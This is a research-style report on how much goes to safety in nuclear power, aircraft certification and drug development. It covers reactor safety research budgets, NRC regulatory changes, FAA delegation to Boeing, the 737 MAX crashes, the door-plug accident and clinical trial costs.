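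The 30% for safety-related interference applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost was 3–4% of the plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion, including $35 million for the containment building, and the cost of that building then doubles. Interference would explain about $10 million of the increase, or 1% of the plant's original cost. The 30% therefore doesn't show that safety rules caused 30% of the rise in the cost of nuclear plants. We also can't combine it with the 72% for indirect costs, which covers a whole plant over a shorter period.

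Even for the containment, 30% understates what safety added. The researchers counted the AP1000's redesign as research and development, although safety was one of its aims. Some of the loss of morale may have come indirectly from regulation. The figure also covers only the increase in cost, whereas the broadest measure of safety spending would include the building's full cost.

### Core catchers and double containment

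Another way to estimate the cost of safety rules is to compare similar reactors designed for different countries. Heikkilä's master's thesis, *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules* (2025), does this with a cost model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Heikkilä wrote it with MIT and Fortum, a Finnish energy company that owns nuclear plants.

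One comparison is between two South Korean designs, the APR1400 and the smaller APR1000, which its developers adapted to European requirements. The APR1000 has a second containment building around the first. It also has a core catcher, a structure under the reactor that would hold molten fuel if it burned through the vessel. In the model, the outer building costs $156 million and the core catcher $71 million, together about 5% of the plant's $4.6 billion in direct costs.

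The core catcher could add more to the cost through delay, because crews and supervisors are paid while they wait. Workers must finish it before they start on the concrete walls of the containment, which moves that work from month 14 to month 24. In the model, the first core catcher takes ten months if all goes well, 20 months in the median case, and more than 33 months in one case out of ten. By the tenth plant, the median falls to six months.

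The model puts the overnight cost of the APR1000 at $10,400 per kilowatt, compared with $7,300 for the APR1400. Heikkilä attributes a significant part of the gap to the outer containment and core catcher, but the thesis's figures suggest they explain fairly little of it. Even with a proportional share of indirect costs, the two features would add about $510 per kilowatt, or a sixth of the gap. Most of the gap arises because the two plants cost nearly the same in total, while the APR1000 produces almost 30% less power. Some of its other buildings are also larger than the APR1400's, possibly because of safety rules, though Heikkilä could not confirm this.

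Heikkilä also compared two plants with EPR reactors, Hinkley Point C in England and Taishan in China. British regulators required Hinkley to have both analogue and digital control systems, which added $329 million in direct costs for its two reactors, about 3% of the total. The modelled overnight cost is $7,300 per kilowatt at Hinkley and $2,300 at Taishan. Taishan's would be $6,900 with Hinkley's wages and material prices, so differences in design and site explain only $400 of the $5,000 gap.

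That figure probably understates the effect of regulation. British rules reportedly led to 7,000 design changes at Hinkley, and the model includes only a few. The model also relies on American cost data from 1986, adjusted for later price increases, so its results are better for comparing designs than for predicting what a plant will cost.

### Regulation or poor management

Critics of regulation say that disruption is its largest effect and that these studies miss it. The American Action Forum cites a study in the journal *Energy Policy* that found that licensing, regulatory delays and required changes to existing designs contributed significantly to rising costs. The Forum also points to South Korea, where overnight costs fell by 13% for reactors built between 1989 and 2008, while American costs had risen steeply. If a regulator changes the rules after construction starts, a builder may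 have to tear out finished work and redraw plans, which can cost far more than the equipment the new rule requires.

There is also strong evidence of poor management. In interviews cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, American craft workers were unproductive for 75% of scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. In a survey at six plants, shortages of materials and tools, which have little to do with safety rules, accounted for 27% of unproductive time. Productivity in nuclear construction also fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally.

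More recent projects had similar problems. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the abandoned VC Summer project in South Carolina, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume, even though both projects used large factory-made sections meant to speed up the work. The researchers suggest that gaps in skills and training, and the extra steps needed to check the sections' quality, may have slowed the work.

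The effects of regulation and management on nuclear construction costs overlap. A new rule can make a crew wait for revised drawings, but the wait will be longer if the builder started with an unfinished design. South Korea's record doesn't separate the two. Builders there have finished plants faster when one engineering company led several projects, so good management may explain part of the country's success. Independently verified cost data from South Korea, China and Japan are also largely missing.

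Differences between national rules can also prevent builders from repeating a design. In Heikkilä's model, the indirect costs of the APR1000 fall by 56% between the first plant and the tenth, and a country that requires a modified design loses some of that saving. The loss may be small in practice, because Heikkilä assumes that builders learn from repetition, while Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later American plants of the same design usually cost more.

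The evidence suggests that regulation and poor management both raised costs substantially. It doesn't reliably show how much each contributed, and it gives no figure for the share of a plant's total cost that goes to safety.

### Changes to American rules since 2025

In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. Their goals included starting construction of ten large reactors by 2030 and quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050, according to the Congressional Research Service. One of the orders, Executive Order 14300, directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster.

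The NRC issued most of its proposals in 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on a 553-page proposal in July. The commission has also proposed changing how it oversees existing plants, to remove outdated requirements and focus on the largest risks (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). By early September, the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rules that the order called for, according to *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors.

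The NRC has already finalised some changes. Early in 2026, it completed Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors of any type. In October, it finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors built under Energy Department or War Department programmes (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still meet NRC requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the one the government tested.

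In November, the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that reviews reactor safety. The committee will concentrate on new reactor types and other issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Supporters expect lower costs without loss of safety. Korsnick told Congress that modernisation "is not about reducing safety standards" and would direct attention to the issues that matter most. The Nuclear Energy Institute also expects more predictable reviews to make it easier for utilities and investors to commit to new plants. Its members would benefit directly from lower costs and more predictable reviews.

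Critics fear that the NRC is removing real protection. The commission has proposed to drop the principle of minimising radiation exposure, which ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) describes as a foundation of American radiation safety for 50 years. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group for stricter nuclear safety, is worried about security, and his *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) compares the commission's current approach with the one it took before the September 11 attacks.

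Weaker security rules could greatly reduce the share of plant staff who work in safety, security and compliance. If a typical one-reactor plant halved its number of guards, that share would fall from 25% to about 18%.

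## Government budgets: reactor safety research in the early nuclear era

US taxpayers paid for much of the research into whether safety equipment, such as an emergency pump, would save a reactor. Owners' accounts include the price of the equipment but not the cost of that research. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear programmes until 1975, both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The AEC's Division of Reactor Development controlled the research money. The staff who reviewed licence applications had no research budget of their own, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*, a chapter from Susan Stacy's history of the government's reactor testing site.

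Reliable yearly totals are hard to find for the 1950s. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), an official history of nuclear regulation, puts the Atomic Energy Commission's spending on reactor safety research at about $24 million in fiscal year 1963 and an estimated $35.4 million in 1966.

These amounts can't be converted directly into a share of the civilian reactor development budget, because the budget of the division that spent them also covered reactors for submarines, merchant ships and rockets. The share also depends on the type of reactor. Nearly all American commercial plants have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979) found that the government spent nothing on developing them between 1966 and 1976, because it had left that to manufacturers, mainly General Electric and Westinghouse. Federal light-water research in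 those years aimed only to confirm that the reactors were safe. Its safety share was therefore 100%, though this research was only part of the AEC's reactor spending.

The AEC's spending on safety research in 1966 was about half the $68 million price of a nuclear plant that a New Jersey utility ordered in 1963.

### Destructive tests

From the early 1950s, the AEC sponsored hundreds of small safety experiments, many of them at its testing station in Idaho. In the SPERT series, which began in 1955, researchers caused power surges in small reactors, some large enough to destroy the core. They found that several natural effects limit such surges. For example, the chain reaction in a light-water reactor depends on water to slow its neutrons, so it stops if the water turns to steam.

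But after the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying, and at first gives off up to 7% as much heat as the reactor produced before it shut down. Without cooling water, that heat is enough to melt the core. SPERT offered little guidance on this danger, which grew in the mid-1960s as manufacturers moved from plants of a few hundred megawatts to plants of about 1,000.

By 1966, the AEC's expert advisers doubted that the containment building would hold if a core melted in one of the largest plants. Public safety then depended on emergency core cooling systems, which flood the core with water after a pipe breaks, but nobody had tested one in a real reactor accident.

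### The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility

The AEC already planned to stage such an accident. In 1963, its contractor Phillips Petroleum began a $19.4 million programme to build the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, or LOFT, a small reactor with its own containment building. Operators would break an 18-inch pipe, leave the emergency sprays off, let the core melt and measure how much radioactive material escaped.

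In January 1964, the AEC expected to run this test by the winter of 1968. By mid-1965 the expected date was April 1969, and by early 1970 the AEC did not expect tests with a nuclear core until late 1974. Those tests began in December 1978, after American utilities had built dozens of large plants.

Money was only one cause of the delay. Manufacturers changed the metal they used to encase fuel, so Phillips had to redesign the test core and repeat its safety studies. In 1967, the AEC changed the project's purpose from watching a core melt to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent melting. This change nearly halted construction for two years. AEC officials also thought Phillips managed the work badly.

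Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor development division, insisted on strict quality standards, arguing that a faulty part could ruin the results. Phillips replied that a reactor built to have an accident didn't need to meet the standards of a commercial plant. Shaw won, which further delayed LOFT and made it more expensive to build. Spending on it rose from $1.2 million in fiscal 1964 to an estimated $5.2 million in 1966, or 15% of all AEC spending on safety research, but didn't produce a result that regulators could use.

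### Competition from the breeder reactor

Shaw's main interest was the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes by turning common uranium into plutonium. The AEC's commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them also wanted it built quickly, because they expected it to provide almost unlimited energy.

By the late 1960s, the Vietnam War and new social programmes had strained the federal budget. The Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing large numbers of reactors that it had judged to be safe. This was awkward for the AEC, because a strong argument for more research would also cast doubt on its licences. It replied that construction permits were not licences to operate and that many safety issues remained open. The bureau refused the large increases that the AEC wanted but didn't insist on a cut.

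Shaw then moved money from light-water research to breeder safety. According to Walker, spending on light-water research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in 1970, although no commercial breeder was in service. If light-water spending was $23 million in both years, the breeder's share of safety research rose from about 18% to about 23%.

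Some people in Idaho suspected Shaw of diverting LOFT's money to breeder development. Stacy reports that the AEC held back funds that Congress had approved for LOFT, but Walker found that LOFT's allocations rose gradually. The evidence of harm is clearer for smaller projects. The AEC suspended or ended several of them, and its Idaho contractor laid off researchers.

### Emergency cooling and the 1972 hearings

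In late 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. They heated a nine-inch model core with electricity, let the water escape through a break, and then pumped in emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break.

The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. It had a shorter core than a power reactor's 144-inch one, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, which made it easier for the water to bypass the core. But nobody had predicted the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations behind the emergency systems in real plants.

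Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also found that the metal tubes around the fuel became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Manufacturers said the tubes would hold up as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F, but brittle tubes could shatter and block the flow of water.

When the AEC's regulatory staff tried to follow up, they learned that the Idaho team had taken its test model apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT would lose their jobs within months unless more money arrived. The AEC asked the White House budget office for emergency funds and received $2 million. A senior AEC manager told Congress that the agency needed another $30 million or $40 million, more than it was spending on light-water research in a year.

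The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet, but the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June, the commission issued interim rules that limited the temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,300°F. To comply, some plants would have to reduce their power, by 2% at one New York reactor and 7% or 8% at two in Florida. These reductions were partly due to missing research, because the AEC had to allow for effects it had not measured.

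The rules didn't settle the matter. In December 1971, a licensing board said it didn't have enough information to approve the New York reactor, and in January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings on emergency cooling that continued, with breaks, into 1973. Critics of nuclear power cross-examined the AEC's own experts, and engineers from its laboratories testified that they doubted the computer programs that predicted how the systems would perform. Some had already raised these doubts privately. Oak Ridge's head of nuclear safety, for example, had written to the AEC about "the wide gaps in our knowledge". The final rules, issued at the end of 1973, lowered the limit to 2,200°F.

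LOFT's later tests generally showed that emergency cooling worked better than the rules assumed. Walker also concludes that the open questions turned out to be ones that time, money and effort could resolve. The hearings therefore showed that the AEC had licensed the reactors before it had the evidence to prove they were safe, but they didn't show that the reactors were unsafe.

### The regulator gets its own research office

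The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Reactor development went to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and regulation went to the newly created NRC. The act also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask reactor developers to pay for safety experiments.

The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* (1986) reports the office's budget over its first decade. The table also gives the amounts in 1985 dollars, converted at the inflation rate implied by the Academies' figures for electricity companies' research. The last column covers contracts with the Idaho laboratory, where LOFT was the most expensive project.

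| Fiscal year | NRC research budget | In 1985 dollars | Idaho's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52m | $98m | About 40% |
| 1981 | $209m | $255m | 39% |
| 1986 (planned) | $108m | About $105m | Under 18% |

The budget peaked two years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and then fell by about half. After inflation, the NRC planned to spend only slightly more in 1986 than in 1975, although far more reactors were running.

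Three Mile Island also changed what the NRC studied. Early research had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the accident began with minor faults, including a valve that stuck open. The AEC had commissioned a broader study of what could go wrong, the *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975. Critics found serious flaws in it, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the 1975 study had nevertheless identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. After the accident, the NRC moved money towards complex accidents and risk assessment, ended LOFT, and cancelled its research on advanced reactors.

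The Academies' figures for 1986 give a safety share that depends heavily on what is counted. The NRC planned to spend $109 million on research, nearly all of it on safety, and the Department of Energy planned to spend $182 million on civilian nuclear research and development. NRC research was 37% of the combined total. Counting the roughly $50 million of the department's money labelled light-water safety would raise the share to 55%, but most of that money was for closing LOFT and for removing and studying the damaged core at Three Mile Island. The department's programmes for uranium enrichment, naval reactors and radioactive waste were each larger than the NRC's research programme, and adding them to the total would reduce the NRC's share to below 18%.

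Research was also about a quarter of the NRC's own budget, which was $431 million in 1986 according to figures in *1987 NRC budget*, an article in the trade magazine *Nuclear News*. That share shows how a regulator divides its money between research and other work, such as inspections, but it is a poor measure of how much a country spends on reactor safety.

In 1986, a National Academies committee wrote that the American safety research programme was "widely perceived to be in trouble". Budgets were falling, and the country planned to close all its large experimental facilities for studying current commercial reactors.

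In its latest budget request, the *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, published in 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed further cuts. It requested $892 million, 8.1% less than it received for 2026. Spending on reactor safety, which includes licensing and inspection, would fall from $502 million to $461 million, partly because of a reduction in reactor research. The summary tables divide spending by type of facility, so they don't give a total for the research office. Comparisons with earlier years will also become harder because the NRC's 2026 reorganisation plan moves technical training into that office, whose budget could then grow without any increase in research.

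### Why companies underpay for shared knowledge

When a company pays for an experiment on emergency cooling, the results may help every owner of a similar reactor, including its competitors, whereas buying an emergency pump protects its own reactor. Suppose an experiment costs $30 million and would save each of 50 plants $2 million. The owners would gain $100 million in total, but none of them would pay $30 million to save $2 million. Each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, even if it spends the right amount on its own equipment.

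Reactor manufacturers behaved much as this argument predicts. In the late 1960s, the AEC urged them to take over more of its safety research, and they refused. An adviser who met them got the impression that they expected the AEC to pay for answers because it had raised the questions. Yet they were willing to lose money on early fixed-price plants. Estimates cited by Cohen put those losses at up to $1 billion, though the manufacturers probably didn't plan to lose that much. One billion dollars would have funded more than 40 years of light-water safety research at the 1970 rate.

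But they probably had motives besides free-riding. Manufacturers already paid for their own tests of emergency cooling and shared the cost of some government projects. They also believed that their designs were safe and that the AEC was studying accidents that would almost never happen. They complained that its research came too late to be useful, which was fair, at least for LOFT.

The National Academies committee believed that the manufacturers spent tens of millions of dollars a year on safety research in the mid-1980s, but couldn't estimate the amount accurately because the data were confidential. In contrast, Congress required a yearly outside review of the NRC's research. One of these reviews, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review and evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program*, commented on the proposed budget programme by programme.

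Public funding doesn't guarantee that the research gets done or that anyone sees the results, because an agency that wants a technology to succeed can have its own reasons to avoid bad news. The AEC had no competitors, yet it cut light-water research to support the breeder reactor and tried to hide test results that might delay licences.

Companies can also share the cost. In 1972, electricity companies founded the Electric Power Research Institute, whose members pay according to how much power they produce. It spent about $65 million on nuclear research in 1985, but only about a third of that went to safety, an amount equal to roughly a fifth of the NRC's research budget. Membership is voluntary, so a company can still leave the cost to others. However, plant owners must now pay NRC fees, which help fund safety research and would cover about 85% of the agency's 2027 budget.

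## Aircraft certification: programme costs and safety staffing

Aircraft makers, like reactor owners, need a regulator's approval, but in American aviation the makers' own employees do most of the approving. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approves a design by issuing a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. A production certificate then allows the maker to mass-produce the aircraft.

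### From application to type certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The maker begins by briefing the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applying for both certificates. The FAA assigns a project manager, decides how many staff it needs and starts to assess the risks.

The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. It can write special conditions for unusual features, grant exemptions, or accept a different way of reaching the same level of safety. These decisions strongly affect cost because they determine what the maker has to prove.

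Next, the maker writes plans for showing compliance with each rule. Analysis may be enough for some rules, while others need an inspection, a ground test or a flight test. Software follows separate standards, which a later section covers.

While the maker builds prototypes and prepares its factory, the FAA audits its quality system. Inspectors also check that the prototypes match the approved drawings, so that the test results apply to the approved design. Official flight tests follow. Those for the 787-10, a stretched version of an existing Boeing airliner, took 900 hours on three aircraft, according to a magazine published by Siemens, which sells engineering software.

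The FAA issues the type certificate once the maker has shown compliance with the whole certification basis, and the production certificate after a final review of the factory. It continues to oversee the aircraft in service, and if a dangerous fault appears, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every affected aircraft.

The maker remains legally responsible for compliance throughout, as a guide by the FAA and industry explains. The FAA's job is to confirm that the maker has complied.

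### Certification's share of development cost

Aircraft makers don't publish what they spend on certification, so the available estimates are weak. For large airliners, only total development costs are public. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Aircraft Development Costs* puts them, in 2004 dollars, at $7.0 billion for the Boeing 777, $13.4 billion for the 787 and $14.4 billion for the Airbus A380. Each $100 million spent on certification would be 1.4% of the 777's total or 0.7% of the 787's.

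Siemens puts the cost of certifying a small aircraft at $1 million for a model with up to three seats and $25 million for a larger class. Both figures are round numbers, and Siemens benefits if manufacturers replace physical tests with simulation.

Computational Design Lab's *Unit cost*, an online lesson in aircraft design, breaks down the fixed cost of a small aeroplane. The amounts come from a teaching model, not a real company's accounts.

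| Fixed cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $59.0m | 62% |
| Tooling | $32.8m | 34% |
| Development support | $2.7m | 3% |
| Flight test operations | $0.6m | 0.7% |
| Total | $95.2m | |

The lesson's code labels the whole $95.2 million as the cost of certification, so a reader could take certification's share to be 100%, or 0.7% by counting only flight tests. Dividing Siemens's $25 million by that total would give 26%, but the two figures may describe quite different aircraft.

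Even an aircraft maker with complete accounts would struggle to give one figure for the cost of certification, because its engineers calculate the loads on a wing both to design it and to prove to the FAA that it is strong enough.

### Rewriting the rules for small aircraft

Certification costs can also keep safety equipment out of aircraft. Suppose it costs $1 million to get a new autopilot approved for an old model of four-seat aeroplane. If 500 owners buy one, approval adds $2,000 to the price of each. If only 50 do, it adds $20,000, and many owners will keep flying without an autopilot.

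Manufacturers and pilots' groups used this argument to press for simpler rules. An FAA advisory committee set a goal of doubling safety while halving the cost of certification. In 2013 Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act, which ordered the FAA to rewrite Part 23, its design rules for small aeroplanes.

The new rules took effect in August 2017 and cover aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. They state the result a design must achieve, whereas many of the old rules specified how to build a part. Makers can show that a design complies by following industry standards that the FAA has accepted.

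In 2014, the FAA had already made it easier to add angle-of-attack indicators to old aircraft by simplifying their approval. These indicators help pilots see when a wing is close to stalling. The case for light regulation is strong here, because a pilot can usually fly safely without the indicator if it breaks. It is weaker for an autopilot, which can itself put the aircraft in danger. Certification is only one reason small aircraft are expensive, and a later section covers another, the cost of lawsuits.

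Makers of light-sport aircraft declare that their aircraft meet industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. In July 2025, the FAA expanded this category and dropped its general weight limit of 1,320 pounds. The new certification rules took effect in July 2026.

If such changes work as intended, aircraft will become safer while manufacturers spend a smaller share of their budgets on certification, so a falling share would be a sign of success.

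### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years. Under its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization, it authorises a unit within a company to approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. The company still pays the unit's members, but they must act independently of the company when they do this work. They know the product well, and delegating to them frees the FAA's own engineers to concentrate on new or critical features.

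In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. That percentage is a share of activities, so a minor check may count as much as a review of the flight controls.

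Delegation also moves safety spending from the government's budget to the company's. A maker that pays 1,000 people to do the regulator's work will have a higher safety share than one whose government does the same checks, even if their aircraft are equally safe.

The risk is a conflict of interest. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

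### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

At the time, Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 members. An international review counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw the unit, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers. By either count, the unit had more than 60 members for each FAA engineer, and those engineers also did their own certification work.

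The unit made up about 1% of Boeing's workforce of roughly 153,000 at the end of 2018. Like other counts of dedicated staff, this figure leaves out most people who do safety work. The workforce total also includes Boeing's military and space businesses.

The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that this delegation was excessive and had weakened oversight.

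The international review also doubted that 24 engineers were enough, but more staff would not have solved every problem. House investigators found several cases in which unit members knew about safety concerns but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

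In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of unit members also said they had experienced "undue pressure". Financial penalties gave the company little reason to change. In a 2015 settlement that closed 13 FAA enforcement investigations, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015% of its gross profits from 2010 to 2015, which exceeded $80 billion.

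Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. As a result, some parts of the aircraft didn't have to meet newer rules, and reviewers concentrated on what had changed. The House investigators argued that engineers therefore treated MCAS as a small addition and didn't fully study how its failure would affect pilots and other systems. A Transportation Department committee disagreed, and the experts it interviewed all said that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer.

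Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification followed FAA regulations. If it did, Boeing paid the cost of compliance and still produced a dangerous aircraft.

### The plan to cut quality inspectors

In early 2019, Boeing had just over 3,000 quality inspectors in the Seattle area. They checked and signed off on each of the tens of thousands of tasks that go into building an aircraft. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs* reported that Boeing planned to drop thousands of these checks and cut about 450 inspector jobs that year, and perhaps as many again in 2020.

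Boeing said the changes would improve quality. It planned to redesign and automate work to rely less on a second person to catch mistakes. That aim is reasonable, since preventing a fault is usually better than finding it later, and spending less on inspection doesn't necessarily make a product less safe.

The machinists' union objected to how Boeing chose which inspections to drop. According to GeekWire, the union said that inspectors and mechanics often fixed defects together without recording them, and that Boeing then removed inspections where the records showed no defects. If so, the most effective inspections could have looked the least necessary. Gates reports in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that inspectors also pointed to an audit that had missed one of its quality targets, and that Boeing replied that the audit had served its purpose by finding problems.

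After the union's opposition and the MAX crashes, Boeing did not make the full cut of 900 jobs (Gates, 2024, *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*). The company says it has restored any checks it removed under the plan.

### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline didn't need. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely.

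The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets, and others closed it the next day, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Nobody created the required record of the removal, so no inspector checked the closed plug.

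That makes it hard to blame the 2019 plan. Boeing's procedures still required an inspection, but without a removal record nobody knew one was due. More inspectors would have helped only if one had happened to notice the missing bolts.

Boeing's instructions for removing parts were a known problem. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) describes a document of more than 50 pages with more exceptions than cases in which workers had to follow it. Boeing substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and sent employees 12 quality alerts about it from 2020 to 2023. The investigators blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight.

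The FAA had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers overseeing Boeing's production, with five of the inspectors assigned to the 737. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at the Renton factory, where Boeing assembles the 737, and reported 68 possible violations. None specifically mentioned the instructions for removing parts, although 16 compliance cases since 2018 had involved those instructions.

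The NTSB blamed the way the FAA planned its audits and kept its records, which made repeated problems hard to spot. The FAA normally destroyed records of violations five years after closing a case. It also used a risk score to decide how many audits each factory needed, but Boeing's plants were so large that they would always receive the highest score, so the score couldn't show whether a plant was getting worse. Counting inspectors or audits would not have revealed any of these weaknesses.

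### The 2024 expert panel

After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety management and the Boeing unit to which the FAA delegates certification work. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It finished in February 2024, shortly after the door-plug accident. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

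By then the delegated unit had more than 1,000 members. The panel judged this number sufficient but found that experience was declining, because many senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic. It also heard that the FAA office overseeing the unit was losing experienced people.

Boeing had moved the unit away from the managers who design and sell aircraft, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Company supervisors could still punish members through their pay or their ranking for furloughs, and some members told the panel that their assignments had changed after they raised concerns.

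The panel also examined executive pay. Only about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for executives in 2022 depended directly on product safety. This figure measures incentives rather than spending.

### Changes since the accident

The FAA stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, put more inspectors in its factories and began hiring more than 15 additional inspectors for Boeing and its suppliers. Adding all of them to the 23 already overseeing production would have raised the number by about two-thirds. Boeing added inspections at its own plant and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the 737's fuselage. In its September 2024 *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

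By 2027, Boeing must also have a safety management system that meets FAA rules. Such a system requires a company to look for hazards, assess the risks and check that its precautions work. Boeing already had a voluntary one when it built the Alaska Airlines aircraft, but the NTSB found that it didn't identify the risk that led to the accident. Most of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not yet been trained on these systems.

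The FAA has since returned some delegated authority to Boeing. It had taken over the final airworthiness approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's authority to run the delegated unit for three years from June 2025.

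## Drug development cost studies: trials and safety monitoring

Drug companies, like aircraft makers, can't easily separate the cost of safety from other development costs, because the same clinical trial can test both whether a drug works and whether it harms people.

### From the laboratory to Phase 4

In the preclinical stage, a company studies a possible drug in cells and animals, partly to find poisonous effects and choose a safe starting dose. In phase 1 trials, it gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what doses they can tolerate. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug helps patients with the disease, and for common side effects. Phase 3 trials test it on many more patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results are good, the company applies for approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug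 regulator. Phase 4 covers research after the drug goes on sale.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated averages for each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. The last column of the table shows the cost of one successful drug in 2018 dollars.

| Stage | Main question | Patients per trial | Length | Chance of moving on | Cost |
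|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Is it safe enough to try in people? | | 31 months | 68% | $11.8m |
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 51 | 28 months | 60% | $7.1m |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | 235 | 34 months | 36% | $21.0m |
| Phase 3 | Does it work, and is it safe enough? | 630 | 38 months | 66% | $89.3m |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | | 16 months | 88% | $2.6m |
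| Phase 4 | What happens in wider use? | 708 | 37 months | | $40.9m |

The total cost is $172.7 million. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives an overall chance of 8.5%, so companies have to start about 12 drugs in the preclinical stage for each one that reaches the market.

### Four estimates of the cost of a drug

The most widely cited estimate of drug development costs comes from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which uses data that outsiders can't see. DiMasi and his colleagues surveyed ten companies about 106 randomly selected drugs and attributed the cost of abandoned drugs to those that won approval.

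Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used only public information, mainly companies' reports to investors. They found usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018 (Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues, 2022, *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*). Most of the companies were small or medium-sized, according to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*.

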